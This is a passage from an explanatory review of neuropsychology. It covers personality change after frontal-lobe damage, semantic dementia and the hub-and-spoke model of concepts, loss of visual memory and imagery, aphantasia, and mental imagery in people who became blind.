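The figure for diagnosed disorders hardly varies, while the broad one ranges from about two in five to three in four. Burns and colleagues advise caution about the broad figure. They also found little evidence that patients' personalities changed much further over the years, although many of the follow-up studies had fewer than 50 participants. If Gage recovered as fully as Macmillan believes, he was probably unusual. Burns and colleagues could not link personality change after head injury to particular places in the brain, because few studies had examined this well. The evidence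 implicating the ventromedial region therefore comes mainly from smaller groups of patients with more confined damage.

### A tumour that grew back

When a brain lesion is permanent, researchers can only compare the person's behaviour before and after the damage. In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow reported a case that allowed several comparisons. In 2000 a 40-year-old schoolteacher in Virginia began collecting child pornography and made sexual advances towards his young stepdaughter. He had been interested in pornography since adolescence, but he said he had never before been attracted to children. A court convicted him and let him enter a treatment programme instead of prison, but the programme expelled him for propositioning staff and other clients.

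The night before his sentencing he went to hospital with a headache. He was unsteady on his feet and could no longer write legibly or copy simple drawings. A scan showed a large tumour pressing on the right orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eye socket. After surgeons removed it, the urges disappeared. He completed a treatment programme, and about seven months after the operation he moved back in with his family. In October 2001 the headaches returned and he secretly began collecting pornography again. The tumour had grown back, and the urges went away after surgeons removed it a second time.

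The man's behaviour eased after surgeons removed the tumour, returned when the tumour did, and eased again after the second operation. Something else, such as trouble in his marriage or a desire he had hidden for years, might explain why the behaviour began at 40, but it would explain the whole sequence only if it had also eased and returned at those times. A common cause of both the tumour and the behaviour is also hard to find, since nothing in his marriage or his past could have made the tumour grow. The improvement after each operation also suggests that the tumour had disturbed working tissue without destroying it.

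The case is weaker on other points. The man had strong reasons to behave well after the first operation, since he had narrowly avoided prison, and doctors had to rely partly on what he told them about his urges. A large tumour also presses on neighbouring areas, so the orbitofrontal cortex may not have been the only region involved. He knew throughout that what he was doing was wrong, but as with EVR, that knowledge had lost much of its influence over what he did.

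### Could disability and grief explain the change?

People with serious injuries can lose their jobs, independence and friends, and any of these losses might make them withdrawn or bad-tempered. This makes it hard to tell whether brain damage itself changed someone's personality, especially when personality change is defined broadly. The signs of it that Burns and colleagues found in the literature included loneliness, lower employment and reduced physical functioning, which could follow from a broken back as easily as from a damaged brain. In Gage's case, the historian Zbigniew Kotowicz argued that people's reactions to his scarred face could explain much of his bad behaviour. Macmillan replies that Gage showed himself in public, and that he looks self-assured in a photograph identified in 2008.

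A fairer test compares people with brain injuries to people who have injured only other parts of the body. The psychiatrist Jeffrey Max reviewed studies that did this in children. About two years after a severe brain injury, 54% to 63% of children had developed a new psychiatric disorder, compared with 4% to 14% after injuries to bones or joints. Both groups had been through an accident and hospital treatment, so those experiences cannot account for most of the difference. However, these disorders include depression and attention problems as well as personality change, and a severe brain injury usually disrupts a child's life for longer than a broken leg does.

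Sometimes a patient's behaviour recovers while a physical disability remains. *Transience of Dysexecutive Syndrome But Permanence of Motor Deficits* describes a woman with a recurring tumour beneath the frontal lobes. She became detached and irritable, swore uncontrollably, threw things, and ate whatever was put in front of her, even after a full meal. Her left side was also weak, mainly the arm. The behavioural problems passed but the weakness was permanent, which is hard to explain if her disability had caused the outbursts.

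The psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols made the comparison on a larger scale in *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015). They surveyed 248 relatives, recruited through online support groups, of people with one of three progressive diseases. Frontotemporal dementia damages the frontal and temporal lobes and often alters behaviour before memory. Alzheimer's disease usually affects memory first. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control movement, so people gradually lose the ability to walk, speak and breathe. ALS causes at least as much physical disability as the other two diseases and gives at least as much reason for grief.

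Relatives answered questions about whether the patient still seemed like the same person, such as whether they felt they still knew who the patient was and whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. They also rated the patient's symptoms and how much the patient's traits had changed, including moral traits such as honesty. Patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed to have changed the most, followed by those with Alzheimer's disease and then those with ALS.

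Strohminger and Nichols then fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions that estimates how strongly each kind of change predicts another when the rest are held constant. Moral change was the main predictor of whether a patient seemed like a different person, and memory loss had no measurable effect. In the model, illness damaged the relationship between patient and relative only by making the patient seem like a different person.

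Memory loss may still have had an effect too small for this survey to detect, and hardly any of these patients would have had amnesia as pure as Molaison's. The survey also took place only once, so a relative who already resented the patient may have given worse ratings for both morals and identity. The survey does not measure whether a patient really is the same person, a question on which philosophers disagree.

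The ALS comparison is also imperfect, because the disease kills cells in the motor cortex as well as in the spinal cord, and up to half of patients develop some change in thinking or behaviour. These changes should make patients seem more altered to their families, which would narrow the gap between ALS and frontotemporal dementia. The gap might be wider if the comparison were with a disease that damaged only the body.

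## Semantic dementia: losing concepts while the senses still work

Semantic dementia is a form of frontotemporal dementia in which the front of the temporal lobes shrinks, usually more on the left, and people gradually lose their knowledge of what things are. *An update on semantic dementia* describes patients who can repeat the word "violin" or "caterpillar" but have no idea what it means. A memory clinic in Cambridge saw 100 patients with the disease over 17 years. Their symptoms began at about age 60 on average, and their median survival was 12.8 years, according to Brucki (2011) in *Brief reviews*.

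Elizabeth Warrington described three probable cases of semantic dementia in 1975. According to *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*, these patients lost the specific features of a thing's meaning before the general ones, while their memory for events held up. Most patients also see, move and find their way around well until late in the disease. *Frontotemporal Dementias*, a clinical review, notes that they nevertheless do badly at learning lists of words, perhaps because many of the words no longer mean anything to them.

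### The same objects in words, pictures and sounds

*Non-verbal semantic impairment in semantic dementia* (Bozeat, Lambon Ralph and colleagues, 2000) reports that ten patients had trouble recognising words, pictures and sounds. A patient who had lost only words would still recognise the pictures and sounds. *Semantic impairment in stroke aphasia versus semantic dementia* (Jefferies and Lambon Ralph, 2006) compares the same ten people with ten stroke patients. Most of the tests used the same 64 items, a mix of animals, birds, fruits, tools, vehicles and household items. In the association test, for example, the patient had to decide whether a camel goes with a cactus, a tree, a sunflower or a rose.

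| Task | Maximum | Healthy average | Average in semantic dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a picture | 64 | 62.3 | 27 |
| Match a spoken word to one of ten pictures | 64 | 63.7 | 46 |
| Choose the associated item, using pictures | 64 | 58.9 | 40 |
| Choose the associated item, using words | 64 | 60.7 | 37 (eight patients) |
| Match a recorded sound to one of 11 pictures | 48 | 41.2 | 22 |

Patients varied widely around these averages. The mildest named 59 pictures and the most severe named one. But a patient who did badly on one task usually did badly on the others, and tended to fail on the same objects across tasks. Familiarity explains part of this consistency, because patients find a zebra harder than a horse in any test, but the consistency remained after Jefferies and Lambon Ralph allowed for familiarity.

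The stroke patients had similar average scores, but whether they knew a particular object depended on the task. They also named many more pictures when the tester gave them the first sounds of the word, as Molaison did with famous names. The same cues did not help three other people with semantic dementia. The stroke patients apparently still had knowledge they could not reach, whereas people with semantic dementia seem to lose the knowledge itself. Some knowledge may remain, however, even when a cue fails.

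The loss extends to touch, smell and taste. In *Distinct patterns of olfactory impairment in Alzheimer's disease, semantic dementia, frontotemporal dementia*, Luzzi, Snowden and colleagues (2007) found that patients with semantic dementia could tell odours apart normally but were severely impaired at identifying them. People with Alzheimer's disease had trouble telling the odours apart.

Piwnica-Worms, Omar and colleagues (2010), in *Flavour processing in semantic dementia*, ran a similar test with jelly beans. Three patients tasted two beans in turn and were as accurate as healthy people at judging whether the flavours were the same. They then had to match the second flavour to one of three labelled pictures. The two patients with more advanced disease scored near chance, and the third was at the bottom of the healthy range. A patient could fail this task by forgetting what a mango looks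 like, even if its flavour was still familiar. But in another task, which needed no pictures, none of the three could reliably say whether two flavours usually go together, as chocolate and coffee do. All six healthy people could.

### Copying a duck after ten seconds

Patients' drawings show which parts of a concept they lose first. Bozeat, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2003), in *A duck with four legs*, asked six patients to draw the 64 objects from their names. The patients' drawings included 53% of the features that most healthy people draw, compared with 95% for healthy people's drawings. The patients drew lamps and other manufactured objects as plain boxes. They also left out the distinctive features of animals, but added wrong ones, such as an extra pair of legs on a duck.

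The researchers then gave three other patients pictures to copy. With the picture in view, the patients made few errors. In another session they looked at the picture, spent about ten seconds counting to 15 once it was out of sight, and then drew it. This time they left out features that few related things have and added features that most related things have. They added wrong features about as often as when they drew from the object's name alone.

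Poor visual memory might explain some of these errors, so the patients also copied meaningless geometric shapes after the same delay. They scored within the range of four healthy people, though on the hardest shapes they averaged 16.7 features, compared with 22 for the healthy group. A slightly weak visual memory would not explain why their mistakes made animals look more typical.

The same drift appears as the disease advances. *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations* (2024) covers 19 patients, one of whom drew a duck with a beak and two legs, then a year later drew one with four legs. Names can change in a similar way. In an earlier study, the name given for the same picture changed over 18 months from "duck" to "swan", then "bird" and finally "animal".

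### The hub-and-spoke model

The leading explanation of semantic dementia is the hub-and-spoke model. Separate sensory and motor regions, the spokes, hold different kinds of information, and they all connect to a hub, the anterior (front) temporal lobes. *Controlled Semantic Cognition* (Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga, 2026) illustrates the model with a pear, which is shaped more like a lightbulb than like an orange. Only its taste, smell and feel group it with the orange.

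When someone sees, peels and eats a pear, several spokes send signals to the hub at about the same time. With repetition, the connections change so that information in one spoke can bring back information in the others. The hub does this for thousands of things by developing a pattern of activity for each. Things that are alike across all the senses get similar patterns, so the pear's pattern is close to the orange's. The next time the person sees a pear, the visual spoke activates the pear's pattern in the hub, and the hub reactivates the taste, the feel and the name.

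Jackson and her co-workers used computer simulations to test whether direct connections between the spokes are enough. They compared seven networks, each with three artificial senses and the same number of units and connections, and trained every network to produce an object's features in one sense from its features in another. The network that was best at grouping objects by their features across all three senses had a single hub, separated from the senses by an intermediate layer, plus a few direct shortcuts. Adding meeting points for pairs of senses made a network worse, because signals could then bypass the hub. These results show which design works well in a small invented world, but the brain may use a different one.

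Recordings from inside the brain offer some support. Tiesinga, Orban and others recorded from electrodes that doctors had placed in the temporal lobes of people with epilepsy. In one task, the patients watched short videos and judged whether the actor was a man or a woman, which requires concepts. In another, they judged which of two simple actions the actor performed. The very front of the temporal lobe responded mainly during the first task, but the analysis covered only the right side of the brain and one easy judgement.

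*Mapping Contributions of the Anterior Temporal Semantic Hub* (2025) explains that ordinary brain scans long failed to show the hub because the usual method loses signal there. Adapted scans do find activity in the hub for pictures, sounds and words. *GRASP* (2026) recorded electrical activity from the scalp and did not find the expected peak at the front of the temporal lobes. However, its task did not isolate concepts from other processes, so the result is not strong evidence against a hub.

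Researchers still disagree about how the hub is organised. Some assign words to the left side and non-verbal knowledge to the right. *Unifying Divergent Conceptions in Nonfluent/Agrammatic and Semantic Primary Progressive Aphasia* (2026) describes a compromise in which both sides serve all concepts, with gradual differences in emphasis. That compromise fits the observation in *Networks for proper versus common name retrieval* (2025) that damage to the left side alone usually makes naming difficult without much loss of meaning. Gonzalez Alam, Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Continuous and Discrete Models of the Anterior Temporal Lobe*, found that connections changed smoothly across most of the region, but not in some patches. Researchers also disagree about the hub's scope. *Valence as principal dimension of the semantic space in primary progressive aphasia* (2025)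 proposes that it binds the sensory features of concrete things, while other regions handle the more abstract parts of a word's meaning.

### Why rare and unusual things go first

Because similar things have similar patterns in the hub, damage tends to blur each thing into its neighbours. For example, a hub might store ten animals, nine with four legs and a duck with two. After damage, a picture of the duck produces activity that is 40% duck and 60% a mixture of the other nine. The activity then favours four legs over two, so the patient draws a duck with four legs. The same blurring hardly affects the number of legs on a dog, because eight of the other nine animals also have four.

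Familiarity protects a concept because frequent use strengthens its pattern. If the duck's pattern kept 60% of its activity, the duck would keep its two legs. A rare animal with typical features would still keep its four legs, though a zebra might lose its stripes. Concepts that are both rare and atypical are therefore at greatest risk.

Patterson, Lambon Ralph and colleagues predicted that this pattern would appear even in tasks that seem to need little knowledge of meaning, such as reading aloud and spelling. Patients do read "pint" to rhyme with "hint". In *"Pre-semantic" cognition revisited*, Jefferies, Rogers and colleagues found that patients did worse on atypical items in all seven tasks, including copying pictures after a delay, and that their errors again moved towards what is typical.

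### Losing animals and plants but keeping tools

Some brain damage removes most knowledge of one category and spares most knowledge of another, which should not happen if a single hub handles all concepts. Warrington and Shallice (1984), in *Category Specific Semantic Impairments*, studied four people recovering from herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection that had damaged both temporal lobes. J.B.R., a 23-year-old electronics student, was shown 48 living things and 48 objects, and identified 6% of the living things and 90% of the objects. S.B.Y., a naval officer, identified none of the living things and 75% of the objects.

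Their definitions of spoken words showed the same gap. J.B.R. defined a compass as "tools for telling direction you are going", but could say nothing about a parrot. The words for living things were about as common as the others, so rarity alone doesn't explain the gap. Warrington and Rosaleen McCarthy had already described a stroke patient with the opposite problem, so living things are not always harder. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* adds that people with this kind of encephalitis typically have some trouble with all concepts, but more with living things.

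Warrington and Shallice proposed that the brain stores sensory and functional knowledge separately. People distinguish a lion from a leopard by its coat, but a jug from a vase mainly by its use, so losing sensory knowledge would do more harm to knowledge of living things. J.B.R.'s results on a wider range of words partly support this. He defined none of the 12 fruits and only one of the 12 precious stones. Precious stones are not alive, but people also tell them apart by appearance. He also failed on most musical instruments but defined ten of the 12 body parts, and the researchers regarded both as anomalies. *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization* cites these exceptions as evidence that the losses do not follow the boundary between living and non-living things.

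In 1998, Alfonso Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton argued instead that evolution had given the brain specialised mechanisms for certain categories, as *Neuropsychological evidence for the temporal dynamics of category-specific naming* describes. Their patient E.W. knew as little about what animals do as about how they look, which is hard to explain if only sensory knowledge is missing. But their theory does not easily explain why some patients lose knowledge of both musical instruments and vegetables, since evolution is unlikely to have provided a mechanism that groups the two.

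Some differences between categories may need neither explanation. In the drawing study by Bozeat and colleagues, patients added more wrong features to animals than to objects, but the difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for how many features animals share. Shared features may explain a modest gap, but they are unlikely to explain one as large as J.B.R.'s or the reverse pattern.

Results from the encephalitis patients are also evidence against a single store of meaning. J.B.R. and S.B.Y. tended to know the same objects each time they saw the pictures, but these were often not the objects they knew when they heard the names. Warrington and Shallice concluded that people have separate visual and verbal stores of meaning. The patients with semantic dementia are better evidence for a shared hub, because they failed on the same objects whether they saw the pictures or heard the names.

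### Why an intact body is not enough

Someone with semantic dementia may see an orange clearly and have hands that could peel it, yet no longer know that it needs peeling. A working body is therefore not enough to preserve a concept. The body could still be part of thinking, because damage to one part of a system can stop it from working even when the other parts are intact.

The disease is a greater problem for the strong embodied view, which predicts that concepts will largely survive damage outside sensory and motor regions. Defenders of this view can question whether the damage lies outside those regions. *The meaning of 'life' and other abstract words* describes a rival account in which the disease destroys stored visual features on the underside of the temporal lobe. Two findings support this account. Patients find it particularly hard to describe what things look, sound or feel like,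 and some understand abstract words better than concrete ones. However, a loss of visual features does not readily explain why patients cannot judge which flavours go together.

Scans may also give an incomplete picture of the damage. *Anterior temporal lobe, word comprehension, and physiology of atrophy* (2025) reports that the most shrunken areas still contain many living neurons, while areas that look normal can be diseased. Some of the loss could therefore come from damage to the sensory regions, the model's spokes. Even if those regions were entirely healthy, semantic dementia could not show that they contribute nothing. In the hub-and-spoke model, a concept needs both the hub and the sensory regions, which supply the features that the hub binds together.

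Movement may even help a failing concept. Coccia, Bartolini and colleagues (2004), in *Semantic memory is an amodal, dynamic system*, followed two patients for four years. The patients could not name many objects unaided, but they did much better when they demonstrated each object's use while naming it. The extra information may have come from the moving hand or from the brain regions that controlled it. The help was limited, because both patients gradually lost the ability to use the objects too, even though the disease does not damage the hands.

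## Loss of visual memory after damage to the visual brain

Some people can see an object well enough to copy it but cannot tell what it is. Neurologists call this associative visual agnosia, and it usually follows damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain or on the underside of the temporal lobes. Unlike semantic dementia, it mainly affects recognition by sight, so someone who cannot identify a bunch of keys by looking may recognize them when they jingle. Some of these patients also cannot draw familiar objects from memory or picture them. They seem to have lost their memory of what things look like, or their access to it.

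### A prediction about amnesia

Rubin and Greenberg (1998), in *Visual memory-deficit amnesia*, asked how losing visual memory would affect people's memories of their own lives. They started from the widely held view that remembering an event reactivates the sensory areas that were active at the time. The sound of a train whistle might bring back the sight of a friend on a platform, which then brings back what she said. If the visual areas cannot respond, the person may not recall her words, even though the areas that store them are healthy. Damage to the visual areas should be especially harmful because people usually say they are reliving an event only when they can picture it.

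Rubin and Greenberg therefore predicted that these patients would lose whole memories of events, not just the visual parts. Amnesia for events before the injury should be worse than amnesia for later ones, because the hippocampus still works and new memories can rely more on sound, touch and emotion. Childhood memories should be no better preserved than recent ones, since they have visual content too. Molaison, by contrast, formed almost no new memories of events but could still talk about his childhood.

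To find suitable patients, they used three criteria from the psychologist Martha Farah:

1. The patient can copy, draw or describe an object that is in view, which rules out poor eyesight or a clumsy hand as the explanation.
2. The patient cannot recognise the object by sight, either by naming it or by indicating what it is for.
3. The patient cannot draw the object from memory, describe how it looks or form a mental image of it.

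Of the 48 screened cases of impaired imagery, 11 met all three criteria. All 11 patients had amnesia that went beyond visual memories. Seven of the case reports covered memory for events both before and after the injury.

| Cause of the damage | Which events the patient remembered worse | Early memories spared? | Possible damage in or near the hippocampus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head injury (M.M.) | Before the injury | No | None reported |
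| Head injury (M.H.) | Before the injury | No | None reported |
| Head injury | Before the injury | No | Yes |
| Encephalitis (L.D.) | Before the illness | No | Yes |
| Encephalitis or stroke (M.S.) | Before the illness | Not reported | Yes |
| Stroke | After the stroke | Yes | None reported |
| Cyst | After the damage | Yes | None reported |

Five of the seven cases fitted the prediction about which events patients would remember less well. Four of those five reports gave enough detail to check early memories, and all four patients had lost them. Both features are rare in amnesia, so they are unlikely to have appeared together in these patients by chance. Damage near the hippocampus does not easily explain the pattern either, because it usually has the opposite effect.

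However, of the four patients with no reported damage near the hippocampus, only two, M.M. and M.H., fitted the prediction. The other two had ordinary amnesia, though the description of the stroke patient's damage did not come from a brain scan and may have missed some damage. M.M. also had damage to the right frontal lobe, so M.H. is the only clear example of this amnesia after damage to visual areas alone. Both M.M. and M.H. could still remember songs from the years they had otherwise lost, as expected if their memories of sounds were intact. Two others among the 11 regained some visual memory, and their memory for events also improved. Many of the reports are old and brief, and some describe the amnesia in a word or two.

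### M.S. and the rhinoceros

Greenberg, Eacott and colleagues (2005), in *Visual memory loss and autobiographical amnesia*, tested M.S. in more depth. He was a 23-year-old police cadet when he fell ill in 1970, probably with herpes encephalitis. He lost colour vision and the left half of his visual field, but what he could see was sharp. He had average verbal intelligence and often finished the newspaper crossword. When he copied a drawing of a rhinoceros, he thought it might be a dog, and when he drew a butterfly from memory, he left out the wings. He recognised none of 30 drawings of animals and none of 30 of fruits and vegetables, though he could name 16 of 30 real household objects.

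An interview about his past tested two kinds of memory: facts about himself, such as names, and particular events.

| Period of life | Personal facts (normal range) | Events (normal range) |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood | 15 (16–21) | 1 (6–9) |
| Early adulthood, before the illness | 14 (17–21) | 4 (7–9) |
| Early adulthood, after the illness | 16 (17–21) | 3 (7–9) |
| Recent | 18.5 (19–21) | 2 (7–9) |

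He scored just below normal on facts and far below normal on events, whatever the period. In another test, the researchers gave him 48 cue words and asked for a memory for each. He produced 31 memories, but only three came from before his illness. They then asked only for earlier memories, using words such as "police" and "school", and he produced 17 memories for 81 words. Healthy people produce at least 28 for 30 words.

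M.S. also rated his memories on scales from 1 to 7. He averaged 1.9 for seeing the event in his mind, compared with 5.4 for healthy people, but he rated hearing it about as highly as they did. His sense of reliving the event was also close to normal, at 4.5 against 4.8, so a person can apparently feel that they are reliving an event with almost no mental picture of it. But he rated the feeling of travelling back in time much lower than healthy people did, at 2.1 against 4.9.

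It is hard to say how much of M.S.'s amnesia came from the loss of visual memory. The illness destroyed most of his right occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, but also his left hippocampus and the tips of both temporal lobes. Greenberg and colleagues argue that hippocampal damage would normally have spared his older memories. But M.S. was only 23 when he fell ill, and retrograde amnesia can reach back 20 years, so he may have had few memories old enough to be spared. Damage to the tips of the temporal lobes also sometimes erases nearly all memory of past events. This damage probably also explains his mild trouble with concepts, since the same region shrinks in semantic dementia. M.H. is therefore better evidence for the theory, even though researchers know more about M.S.

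### An architect who lost his mental images

A person can lose visual imagery and still recognise objects. *The Architect Who Lost the Ability to Imagine* (Thorudottir, Sigurdardottir and colleagues, 2020) describes PL518, a 52-year-old man who had a stroke that affected the back of his brain on both sides. He said his imagery, which he had relied on at work, was "gone". He had trouble with faces and colours, but he scored within the normal range on several tests of object recognition.

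He scored 18 on a questionnaire that runs from 16 (no images at all) to 80 (perfectly vivid images). When he thought of an elephant, he could picture only parts of it. Asked about his last holiday, he gave a few vague details and said he was recalling them almost like a list. But he could still do some tasks that seem to need imagery. He copied a complicated figure almost perfectly. Three minutes later he drew it from memory and scored within the normal range, though he left out some of its main elements.

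The researchers compared him with four other people with strokes in the same part of the brain. One, also an architect, had a lesion more than twice the size of his, but only on the right. All four had similar problems with perception, yet they reported no change in their imagery and scored between 49 and 76. Only two small areas were damaged in PL518 and in none of the others. One was in the right lingual gyrus, but a patient in an earlier report had lost that region on both sides and kept his imagery. The likelier cause is therefore damage to the other area, a small patch of the left fusiform gyrus, which is a ridge on the underside of the brain.

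The evidence for this patch is suggestive, but it depends on one man, PL518. One of the comparison patients had damage in neighbouring parts of the same gyrus and still had mental images. Nobody had measured PL518's imagery before his stroke, and the questionnaire relied on people's own reports of their imagery.

### Twelve lesions and the fusiform imagery node

Other evidence points to a nearby region, part of the left fusiform gyrus. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Visual mental imagery in typical imagers and in aphantasia*, describe an earlier analysis of 27 brain-imaging studies in which this region became active whatever kind of thing people imagined. Researchers named it the fusiform imagery node. Scans of healthy people cannot show whether imagery depends on the node, so Kutsche, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Lesions Causing Aphantasia are Connected to the Fusiform Imagery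 Node*, studied people with acquired aphantasia, the loss of imagery after a brain injury. They found 12 published cases with usable scans and compared them with 887 lesions that had caused other symptoms.

The lesions were scattered across the brain, and only five touched the node. But lesion network mapping, the method used in the amnesia study, linked all 12 to it. The team also searched the whole brain for the connections most typical of aphantasia, without choosing a region in advance, and found the same node.

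The method is disputed, and van den Heuvel's objections apply here too, including his doubts about the kind of comparison Kutsche's team made with other lesions. Michael Fox co-authored this study as well. Askham also mentions a 2020 study in which the technique failed to predict stroke patients' problems from their lesions.

The finding that five of the lesions directly damaged the node doesn't depend on the disputed method. Petrova (2026), in *New research on acquired aphantasia pinpoints specific brain network*, reports that this was more overlap with the node than the team saw for lesions causing other symptoms. However, some of the original case reports contain only flat images of the brain and a doctor's impression of what the patient could imagine. The other seven patients lost their imagery without direct damage to the node, perhaps because their lesions cut it off from other regions.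 The team found that the lesions shared a connection to a bundle of nerve fibres that runs close to the node, but they inferred this from healthy people's brains too.

### Imagery in people with cortical blindness

Damage to primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, can cause blindness even when the eyes are healthy. If imagery works by running vision in reverse, back to this area, people blinded this way should have no mental images. Chatterjee and Southwood (1995), in *Cortical blindness and visual imagery*, examined three such patients and concluded that primary visual cortex is not essential for picturing things from memory.

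Another patient had lost almost all of her primary visual cortex but insisted that she could see. According to *Imagery without perception* (1995), sounds and touches set off mental images, which she may have mistaken for sight. She correctly answered questions about the shapes of letters and the shapes and colours of objects, though she might have answered some of them from stored facts alone. A later patient, known as SBR, had damage confined to the grey matter of the primary visual cortex. He was almost completely blind, yet he reported vivid images, and his brain activity during imagery resembled that of sighted people.

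Some cases are less convincing. Thorudottir and colleagues discuss a blind patient, TN, whose imagery tasks involved imagined actions and mainly activated frontal and parietal areas. He may have been imagining movement more than sight. Some of these patients may also have kept small areas of working visual cortex, since a person can be blind for everyday purposes without losing all of it.

Primary visual cortex may still contribute to imagery in healthy people. Its activity varies with how vivid they say their images are, and magnetic pulses aimed at it can disrupt imagery. It may be functionally relevant to imagery without being strictly necessary, a distinction Ostarek and Bottini make about simulation. Bartolomeo (2026) concludes in *Aphantasia and the Mechanisms of Visual Mental Imagery* that imagery depends on higher-level visual areas on the underside of the temporal lobes, working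 with frontal and parietal regions. In this account, the fusiform node probably links what people know about a thing to how it looks.

Recognition and imagery also seem to depend on partly different processes. Patient H.J.A. had severe trouble recognising objects and faces but kept most of his imagery, roughly the reverse of PL518's condition. Different kinds of imagery can also be impaired separately. *Two visual systems in mental imagery* (1985) describes one patient who had trouble recalling the appearance of faces and animals and the colours of objects, and another who had trouble recalling where things were in relation to one another. A single region in the fusiform gyrus is therefore unlikely to be responsible for all visual imagery.

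### People who have never had mental images

Up to about 4% of people report lifelong weak or absent imagery, known as aphantasia. They see normally, and many discover only as adults that other people mean it literally when they talk about picturing things. They can usually answer questions about appearance, such as whether cherries are a darker red than strawberries. Phillips (2026), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, reviews the usual explanations: people with aphantasia may describe ordinary images in an unusual way, fail to notice their images, have unconscious ones, or have none and solve the tasks by other means. He thinks none of these fits all the evidence, and proposes that aphantasia covers several deficits, each of which leaves other kinds of imagery intact.

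Liu and colleagues scanned ten people with lifelong aphantasia and ten with typical imagery while they tried to picture shapes, colours, faces, written words and a map of France. Similar visual areas became active in both groups, but in those with aphantasia, activity in the fusiform node was less closely coordinated with activity in frontal and parietal areas. This suggests that their brains store the visual information but do not turn it into a conscious picture. The sample was small, and a lifetime without imagery might have altered the connections.

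People with aphantasia tend to remember their own lives in less detail. Monzel, Leelaarporn and colleagues (2024), in *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia*, studied 14 people with lifelong aphantasia and 16 similar people without it. They first checked the difference in imagery with a task that did not depend on self-report. The task shows each eye a different picture, and people usually see only one at a time. Imagining one of the pictures beforehand makes people more likely to see it. The comparison group saw the picture they had imagined 61% of the time, and the aphantasia group 53% of the time, which was not reliably different from chance.

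In interviews, people with aphantasia recalled far fewer details of the event itself than people without aphantasia. They gave fewer visual and other perceptual details, and fewer details about what happened, when and where it took place, and how they felt. They offered about as many general facts and asides, so they were not simply less talkative. They were also less confident in their memories. In the scanner, both groups took a little over three seconds to think of an event in response to a cue such as "a party", so slower recall was not the problem. But people with aphantasia called the memory vivid in only 20% of trials, compared with 86% for the others.

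In the scans, people with aphantasia had less activity in the hippocampus and more in visual areas than the comparison group. In the comparison group, activity in the right hippocampus tended to rise as activity in the left visual cortex fell, but in the aphantasia group the two were almost unrelated. One theory is that the visual areas are so active that they obscure the faint signals needed to form an image. But the whole-brain comparison did not correct for the number of places tested, and the study can't show whether missing images make memories less detailed or a difference in the hippocampus causes both.

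None of these 14 people had anything like M.S.'s amnesia. They may have learned over a lifetime to remember without pictures. Alternatively, their memory may draw on stored visual information that never becomes a conscious image, whereas M.S. could barely use such information. People like PL518, who lose the ability to picture things as adults but still recognise objects, could help to distinguish between these explanations. PL518's vague account of his holiday suggests that his memory suffered, but Thorudottir and colleagues mainly tested his perception, not his memory of his own life.

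## People who lose their sight: visual memories, images and dreams

When disease or injury destroys an adult's eyes, the visual areas of the brain remain but no longer receive signals from the eyes. People blinded in this way can show whether visual memories depend on working eyes. A memory may survive as a fact but not as an image. For example, a man might still know that his mother had red hair and a crooked smile, yet be unable to picture her. Or he might picture her clearly at first, but the image might fade because he no longer sees faces.

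### Hull and Torey

In *The Mind's Eye*, the neurologist Oliver Sacks (2003) compared two men who described opposite experiences. John Hull, a professor of religious education in England, developed cataracts at 13 and lost the sight of his left eye at 17. His right eye began to fail when he was about 35, and he was completely blind by 48. His mental images of his wife, his children and familiar places then faded. He could no longer remember which way a 3 faces unless he traced it in the air with his hand.

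Zoltan Torey lost his sight at 21, in 1951, when acid from a drum at a factory burned his eyes. He was told to rely on hearing and touch and to stop picturing things, but he set out to strengthen his visual imagery instead. He learned to multiply four-figure numbers by imagining the working on a blackboard, with the steps in different colours. He also replaced the guttering on his house alone, using his mental picture of the roof. In Radiolab's *Out of Sight* (2013), Torey described his wife's turned-up nose and her brown eyes flecked with yellow. He had met her five or six years after the accident, so he must have built this image from touch, what people told him and his memories of other faces.

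If Torey described his experience accurately, visual imagery can last for decades without input from the eyes. Hull's account suggests that it can also be lost, even by someone who could see for decades. Two memoirs can't show which outcome is more common, or how accurate the images are. Torey's work on the roof shows that he knew its layout, but he might have managed with touch and a non-visual sense of space. According to Sacks, Torey wondered whether he needed the images.

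Hull's loss was also less complete than it first appears. He told Radiolab that the word "corridor" still made him see one stretching away in front of him, though walking along a real corridor did not. His dreams stayed partly visual. In a 1991 review for The New York Review of Books, Sacks quotes a dream in which Hull was aware of the colours of people's suits and dresses, but not of their faces. The review also quotes a diary entry from June 1983, in which Hull was shocked to find that he could not remember his own face. Although he was losing images of how he looked, in the same entry he could still recall a visual event from when he was 17, when he looked at his left shoulder and thought that he would never see it again without a mirror.

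### Why one man's images faded and the other's lasted

Torey thought Hull had let his images go. Hull said on Radiolab that he had "extinguished" them by choice, because he did not want to live with an outdated picture of his wife. But his diary, *Touching the Rock*, taped between 1983 and 1986, describes distress at images that disappeared against his will. He may only later have come to see the loss as a decision. It is also unclear how quickly the images went. Sacks wrote in 1991 that Hull lost the last of his sight in the late 1970s and his images over about five years, but in 2003 he wrote that Hull lost the last of his sight in 1983 and his images over two or three years.

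After Sacks first wrote about Hull, blind readers sent letters saying that they had kept their visual images for decades. The letters do not show how unusual Hull was, because people who disagreed had more reason to write. They do make it less likely that Hull and Torey differed because Hull lost his sight gradually and Torey lost his in an instant. Dennis Shulman, a psychologist who gradually lost his sight in his teens, told Sacks that he still had vivid images after 35 years. Deliberate training like Torey's is not always necessary either. Arlene Gordon, a former social worker who had been blind for more than 30 years, had no such training, yet she "saw" her arms when she moved them in front of her face.

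Torey may have started with unusually strong imagery, since his father ran a film studio and, when Torey was a boy, gave him scripts to visualise. Nobody knows how strong Hull's imagery was before he went blind. Sacks suggested that Hull's visual cortex might have deteriorated without input, but had no brain scans of either man.

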